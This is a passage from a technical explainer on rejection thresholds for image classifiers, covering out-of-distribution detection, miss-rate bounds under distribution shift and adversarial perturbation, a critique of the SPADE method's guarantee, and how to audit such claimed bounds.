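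In one experiment, a network was trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested on images of dogs. Training didn't require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance scored a random dog image as more foreign than a random image from a known class only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks to separate two causes of failure. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known images and outliers, whereas an ordinary detector has no outliers to learn from. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder outlier collections from the known images. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for methods that use these features. That may be too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images.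 But a detector trained without outliers is unlikely to do better than the linear classifier.

The other cause was irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to select the most informative directions, the Mahalanobis distance ranked the images correctly over ten percentage points more often on average. But the best directions depended on the type of outlier, and those chosen to detect new ImageNet-like classes made textures and wildlife photographs much harder to detect.

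These results support the impossibility argument but do not refute the guarantees that rely on additional information. The method of Liu and colleagues still detects the promised share of outliers even if the features are useless, but it rejects more known inputs to do so. If outliers and known inputs have the same score distribution, detecting 95% of the outliers means rejecting 95% of the known inputs. Guan and Tibshirani's estimate of the outlier share is more vulnerable, because outliers with ordinary features would fall into regions that the method assumes contain no outliers.

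BCOPS avoids part of the problem because it learns from unlabelled inputs that include the outliers. If it received features from a network trained only on known classes, it could not recover any distinction lost in those features. The background models also learn from inputs outside the known classes, but only from those the designer chose as background. Li and colleagues doubt that training on such stand-in outliers fixes the problem. The limit on M shows why, since a broad background can contain very few inputs that resemble the outliers that actually arrive.

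Some poor results come from faulty tests instead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose outlier set included a class that the model had seen in training. A random outlier scored as more foreign than a random known input only 32.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With a corrected protocol, the figure was 91.1%. A designer who measures ρ on outliers should therefore first check that none of them belong to a known class. On a different set of benchmarks, the paper also finds a gap between detectors with and without access to outliers, which agrees with the argument of Li and colleagues.

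## When inputs change or are attacked

The miss rate m_j describes inputs that follow P_j, the distribution of class j when the designer set the thresholds. The per-class bound still holds if some classes later become more or less common. It needs a correction if the inputs within a class change, and it doesn't cover inputs that an adversary alters to obtain a wrong label.

### When only the class proportions change

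The bound e_j ≤ m_j doesn't involve the class proportions, so it still holds when they change, as long as class-j inputs still follow P_j. This is true even for thresholds on label probabilities if the system keeps the old classifier and thresholds. Adjusting the classifier to the new proportions changes its scores, so the thresholds need to be recalibrated.

The error rate among accepted inputs does depend on the class proportions. In the running example with means at 0 and 2 and equal proportions, 4.8% of the class-2 labels assigned under the single-acceptance rule are wrong. If class 2 falls to a tenth of the inputs, this rises to 31%, although both miss rates are still 5%.

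### When the inputs within a class change

Class-j inputs may start to follow a new distribution P′_j, for instance because a hospital has bought a different scanner. The miss rate then becomes m′_j = P′_j(S_j(x) > τ_j), and there are two ways to bound it.

The total variation distance TV(P′_j, P_j) limits how far the probability of any region can change, including the region that class j refuses, so

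m′_j ≤ m_j + TV(P′_j, P_j).

Alternatively, suppose the new density is nowhere more than M times the old one. Integrating over the refused region gives

m′_j = ∫ p′_j(x) dx ≤ M · ∫ p_j(x) dx = M · m_j.

Calibration keeps m_j at or below α_j on average, so the new miss rate averages at most α_j + TV(P′_j, P_j) and also at most M·α_j. With a 5% target and M = 3, the second bound is 15%. The same corrections apply to the cross-class acceptances β_jk.

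Which correction is smaller depends on the change. Suppose night photographs triple their share of a class and the other photographs stay the same among themselves, so that M is 3. If the night share rises from 10% to 30%, the total variation distance is 20%. The limit on the miss rate is then 5% + 20% = 25% using the distance and 3 × 5% = 15% using M. The miss rate can reach the 15% limit if the class's threshold rejects half of the night photographs and no others. If the night share rises from 1% to 3%, the distance is 2%, so the limit using the distance is 7%, while the limit using M is still 15%. A threshold that rejects all night photographs and about 4% of the others would take the miss rate from 5% to 6.9%.

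M is infinite if the class starts producing inputs it never produced before. It is also infinite if the mean of class 1 moves from 0 to 0.5, because the ratio of the two normal densities grows without bound as the input increases. In that second case, the total variation distance is 19.7%, which gives an upper limit of 24.7% on the miss rate. The true miss rate is 7.9%.

A designer who expects a change can calibrate for it in advance. To keep the limit at 5% with M = 3, the target must be 1.67%, which requires at least 59 calibration examples instead of 19. With the other correction, a distance of 3% requires a target of 2%, and if the distance is 5% or more, no positive target is low enough.

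Neither number can be determined from the scores alone, because very different inputs can have the same score. For example, suppose the means are 0 and 4, and every negative class-1 input x turns into −x. The total variation distance is 50% and M is 2, but the distribution of class-1 scores doesn't change, since they depend only on the distance from 0. The miss rate stays at 5%, but the error doubles from 2.07% to 4.1% because class 2 accepts twice as many class-1 inputs.

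Knowing how the class-j scores of class-j inputs have changed would be enough to correct the miss rate, but unlabelled inputs don't show which scores come from class-j inputs. If more inputs have high scores for class 1, class 1 may have changed, class 2 may have become more common, or a new class may have appeared.

The designer can avoid this problem by labeling a small set of new inputs and measuring the new miss rate directly. Suppose they label 100 new class-j inputs and the class-j threshold rejects 5. By the earlier binomial calculation, the new miss rate is at most 10.2% with 95% confidence. This rules out the 15% allowed by M = 3 but doesn't confirm the 5% target. If the threshold rejects 15 of the 100, the miss rate has almost certainly risen, because a true rate of 5% would produce at least that many rejections in only about one in 7,000 such samples.

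These examples have to be a random sample of the class's new inputs. In many systems, people review only the rejected inputs, so confident mistakes never get a correct label and are missing from the count.

### Confidence against feature distance

The number of labels needed for a guarantee also depends on the score. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared two scores, confidence and distance in feature space, using calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. Despite its title, the paper has no experiments with changed inputs, and its guarantee assumes that calibration images and new images come from the same distribution.

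Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Gogulapati then compared five scores: softmax confidence, the entropy of the softmax probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread), the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class, and two combinations of these. Each score had up to 21 thresholds, fixed in advance. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three calibration sizes make 315 rules. For each rule, Gogulapati computed an exact binomial limit on the error among accepted images, using a failure probability of 0.05/315 so that all the limits hold together with 95% confidence. For each score and calibration size, the system used the rule that accepted the most calibration images among those whose limit was below the target.

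With a 5% target, the results were:

| Score | Test images accepted, 250 calibration images | Test images accepted, 1,000 calibration images | Certified limit (1,000) | Observed error (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.8% | 84.8% | 4.04% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 84.8% | 4.03% | 2.05% |
| Feature distance | none | 62.0% | 4.53% | 1.65% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | none | 80.6% | 4.62% | 2.21% |

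With 250 calibration images, no rule that used distance could meet the target, so the system rejected everything. Distance has a low observed error in the last column only because a smaller share of images was accepted. Among the 5,000 images ranked most trustworthy by each score, there were 8 errors for entropy and 48 for distance. The study used a simple distance and a single training run, so other distances might do better. It also tested only errors on known classes, where confidence tends to be strongest.

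The certified limit covers the average error among all accepted images, not the error within each class, so a change in class proportions can invalidate it. The network recognised 97.1% of automobiles but 83.7% of cats, so a stream with more cats would probably contain more errors at the same threshold.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary searches for inputs on which the system fails, so their rarity under P_j offers no protection. Researchers usually limit the adversary to changes of size at most ε, small enough that the correct label stays the same.

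With the means at 0 and 4, the single-acceptance rule labels a class-1 input as class 2 if it lies between 2.04 and 5.96. An adversary who can move inputs by ε can get this result for almost any class-1 input above 2.04 − ε:

| Largest change ε | Class-1 inputs that can get the wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 48.4% |

The miss rate on unaltered inputs is 5% in every row, so it no longer bounds the error.

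The bound can be repaired if the score cannot change too quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by ε changes its output by at most L·ε. If S_j has this property and an input's original score is at most τ_j − L·ε, class j still accepts the altered input. Under the single-acceptance rule, the system then can't assign it to a wrong class. The share of class-j inputs that an adversary can get mislabelled is therefore at most

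P_j(S_j(x) > τ_j − L·ε).

To keep this share at 5%, the designer adds L·ε to the ordinary threshold. If the score in the example is the distance from the class mean, then L = 1. To protect against changes of 0.5, the system accepts inputs within 2.46 of the mean instead of 1.96. The two regions now overlap between 1.54 and 2.46, so the system rejects the 5.5% of unaltered class-1 inputs that fall there. The adversary can mislabel only the 2.5% of class-1 inputs above 1.96. For deep networks, L is often so large that the widened regions would overlap almost everywhere.

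### SPADE: thresholds from a fitted tail

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) starts from the top-class rule. Its method, SPADE, adds thresholds to a trained network without retraining it. SPADE relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values a random quantity takes. According to the review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), researchers realised quite early that anomaly detection can be treated as a problem in this theory.

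The procedure is:

1. Compute the features h(x) of every training example and scale them to length 1.
2. For each class c, measure the distance from each training example to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
3. Keep the distances above a high cut-off and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts y by which they exceed it. In this distribution, the probability of an excess larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) if ξ is zero. σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail falls off.
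4. Choose a small level λ (the paper writes τ) and set the class threshold τ_c to the distance at which the fitted distribution reaches 1 − λ.
5. When the network assigns a new input to class c, reject it if its distance to the k-th nearest training example of class c exceeds τ_c.

The generalised Pareto form is a reasonable choice because, under broad conditions, excesses over a high cut-off approach it whatever the original distribution. This lets the designer set a threshold where a class has few or no examples.

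If a tenth of the class's distances exceed the cut-off and the level λ is 5%, the threshold excludes 5% of that tenth, or 0.5% of the class, so λ is not the miss rate. The paper also describes the fitted model as the distribution of the largest of many distances. Under that description, if the model describes the largest of 100 distances and λ is the same, a single input would exceed the threshold about 0.05% of the time.

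The fit uses only known examples, so it measures how extreme an input is for a class. This means 1 − λ is not the probability that a rejected input is an outlier, although Atienza and colleagues describe their scores in those terms.

A network may place its training examples closer together than new inputs of the same class, so the actual miss rate can be higher than the fitted tail implies. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) sets out conditions under which a fitted tail can support a guarantee. The approximation must improve quickly enough as the cut-off rises, and the guarantee must include an allowance for estimation error. As the dataset grows, the number of examples above the cut-off must also grow while their share of the data shrinks to zero. The paper suggests using about √n of n examples, which leaves about 22 distances for a CIFAR-100 class with 500 training images. SPADE's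 theorem treats the tail distributions as exact.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a training example x* of class c that an adversary changes into x, so that the network names another class c′. It assumes that the features have a Lipschitz constant L. Let b be the feature distance that a pair of examples, one from c and one from c′, exceeds with probability 1 − λ. Then, with probability at least 1 − λ, either the system rejects x or the size of the change is at least

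ε ≥ (b − τ_c′)/L.

The proof follows the features from x* to x and on to x′, the k-th nearest training example of class c′:

1. If the distance from x to x′ exceeds τ_c′, the system rejects x.
2. Otherwise, the distance from x* to x′ is at most L·ε + τ_c′, because the change moves the features by at most L·ε.
3. With probability 1 − λ, the distance from x* to x′ is at least b. Therefore b ≤ L·ε + τ_c′, which rearranges to the bound.

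The classifier therefore rejects any input that a smaller change moves to class c′. If b = 0.33, τ_c′ = 0.30 and L = 15, an adversary must change the input by at least 0.002 to have it accepted as c′. If b = 0.28, the bound is negative and the theorem doesn't rule out any change. The theorem is informative only when the distances between classes exceed those within them.

The third step has a gap because its probability applies to a randomly drawn pair, while the attack determines which x′ is nearest. If 5% of pairs are closer than b, an average CIFAR-10 image has 250 of the other class's 5,000 training images within that distance, and the adversary can move the input towards one of them. The paper describes b as coming from the minimum distance between the classes, but its formula uses the distance between a randomly drawn pair. If b were a lower bound on the distance from x* to its nearest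 example in class c′, the third step would hold for any attack on that x*. λ would then be the share of training examples for which the bound fails, and the adversary could choose to attack those.

For a single training example x*, the designer can replace b with the measured distance from x* to its nearest example in c′. This gives a guaranteed ε for every attack on x* that ends in c′, without relying on a probability. The guarantee still requires a correct Lipschitz constant and covers only training examples, whereas an adversary would normally alter new ones.

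A single L for the whole input space can be so large that the bound is close to zero. Atienza and colleagues therefore prove a second version with a constant that holds only within a radius r of x*. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, these local constants were between about 14 and 16, and the guaranteed ε for one representative image was about 0.0016 to 0.0018. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and stored at the usual 256 levels, the smallest possible change to an image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is more than twice that ε. For that image, the guarantee would cover only the unaltered file, unless the adversary could feed unrounded numbers to the network.

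The appendix has a similar theorem for altered outliers. Its guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of distances between outliers and known inputs.

### How well SPADE detects foreign and attacked inputs

The experiments measure how well the scores rank inputs. The first three columns below show how often a random foreign or attacked input scores as more foreign than a random known one. The last column shows what share of known inputs SPADE rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the foreign or attacked ones. All rows use a ResNet, and the ImageNet rows are averages over two near and three far collections.

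| Test | SPADE | Nearest-neighbour distance | Softmax confidence | Known inputs SPADE rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.9% | 90.7% | 87.7% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.4% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 86.1% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 82.0% | 82.6% | 77.3% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked | 84.5% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 53% |
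| ImageNet, near | 70.0% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 73% |
| ImageNet, far | 89.0% | 89.0% | 85.3% | 39% |

SPADE ranks inputs about as well as the plain nearest-neighbour distance it builds on. Its advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100 when Atienza and colleagues used only a small part of the training set. SPADE's results stayed stable, while those of the plain distance got worse. The choice of network mattered more. On CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as the foreign collection, the ranking figure was 76.0% with a VGG-16 network and 96.3% with a vision transformer.

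None of these results test the guarantee. The thresholds for the last column were set from the foreign inputs, so it doesn't show how many inputs SPADE rejects or mislabels at a chosen λ. Most of the attacks are also larger than the guarantee covers. FGSM, the single-step attack behind the table, normally changes every pixel value by ε. At ε = 0.001, the total Euclidean change to a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.055, which is about thirty times the size the guarantee covers for the representative image.

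The appendix adds stronger attacks. PGD takes many small steps instead of one, and AutoAttack combines several complementary attacks. Averaged over four attack sizes on CIFAR-10, SPADE's ranking figure was 87.7% for PGD and 87.5% for AutoAttack. But these attacks are designed to fool only the classifier. An adaptive version of PGD also targets the detector by reducing the distance to the nearest training example. At ε = 0.01, it lowered the ranking figure only from 86.9% to 86.7%, but the share of known inputs that SPADE had to reject rose from 51% to 56%.

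A single adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness, though the small drop is encouraging. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that such results depend heavily on how testers configure the attack, and that many defences looked much worse once AutoAttack replaced weaker tests. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), an adaptive attack on a different detector, at a larger ε of 8/255, pushed most ranking figures 5 to 10 points below their values under ordinary PGD. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of SPADE.

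### Auditing a claimed bound

An audit starts with a record of the decision rule the system uses, the version of the network and its scores, every threshold, the targets, and how many alternatives the designer tried on the calibration data. The rule matters most, because under the top-class rule the miss rate doesn't bound the error. The record should also separate the target, the certified limit and the observed error, as Gogulapati does, because a low observed error in one test doesn't certify a limit.

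The auditor then needs fresh labelled examples of each class. If a class's threshold rejects 8 or fewer of 300 examples, the result supports a claimed miss rate of at most 5%, at 95% confidence. A class with a true miss rate of 2% would pass this test about 85% of the time. If the threshold rejects 25 or more, the claim is very probably false, since a true rate of 5% would produce that many rejections only about 1% of the time. If it rejects 9 to 24, the auditor needs more data.

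The auditor should also count wrong assignments among the same examples, which measures e_j under either rule. If the system mislabels none of the 300, e_j is at most 1.0% with 95% confidence. Finding the examples takes the most work. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs, a random sample needs about 30,000 inputs to yield 300 of that class. Picking inputs that the system labelled as class j would take less work, but it would leave out the class j inputs that the system assigned to other classes, which are the mistakes the audit is meant to count.

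Repeated audits need the same union-bound correction as limits for many classes. If an auditor computes a 95% limit from new data each month without this correction, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve limits is wrong can reach 46%.

Between audits, the system can count inputs with empty accepted sets without needing labels. If 2% of inputs normally get an empty set and 1,000 arrive each day, a day with 35 or more should occur by chance only about once every two years. A sudden rise can mean that a known class has changed, that a new class has appeared, or that class proportions have shifted, if some classes produce more empty sets than others. Identifying which of these happened requires labels.

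Some failures leave the count of empty sets almost unchanged. If the class means start at 0 and 4 and the mean of class 1 moves to 2, the share of class-1 inputs with an empty set rises only from 2.9% to 3.2%, but the share labeled as class 2 rises from 2.1% to 48.4%. The system would then assign more inputs to class 2, but this increase alone would not reveal the failure because it would also occur if class 2 had become more common.

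Monitoring confidence can miss changes too. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) gives the example of striped textures, which an ImageNet network classifies with high confidence even though they come from a different collection. The paper's method tests a whole sample for a small fraction of anomalies. This test can provide a warning but doesn't measure the new miss rate.

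To audit a guarantee against attacks, the auditor has to check the Lipschitz constant, how the system measures the size of a change, and whether the guaranteed size exceeds one step in pixel value. Testing random samples can't replace these checks. The auditor should also run attacks that target both the classifier and the rejection rule. If the guarantee claims to cover every input within its range, one accepted and mislabelled input in that range refutes it, but failed attacks don't prove it, no matter how many the auditor runs.
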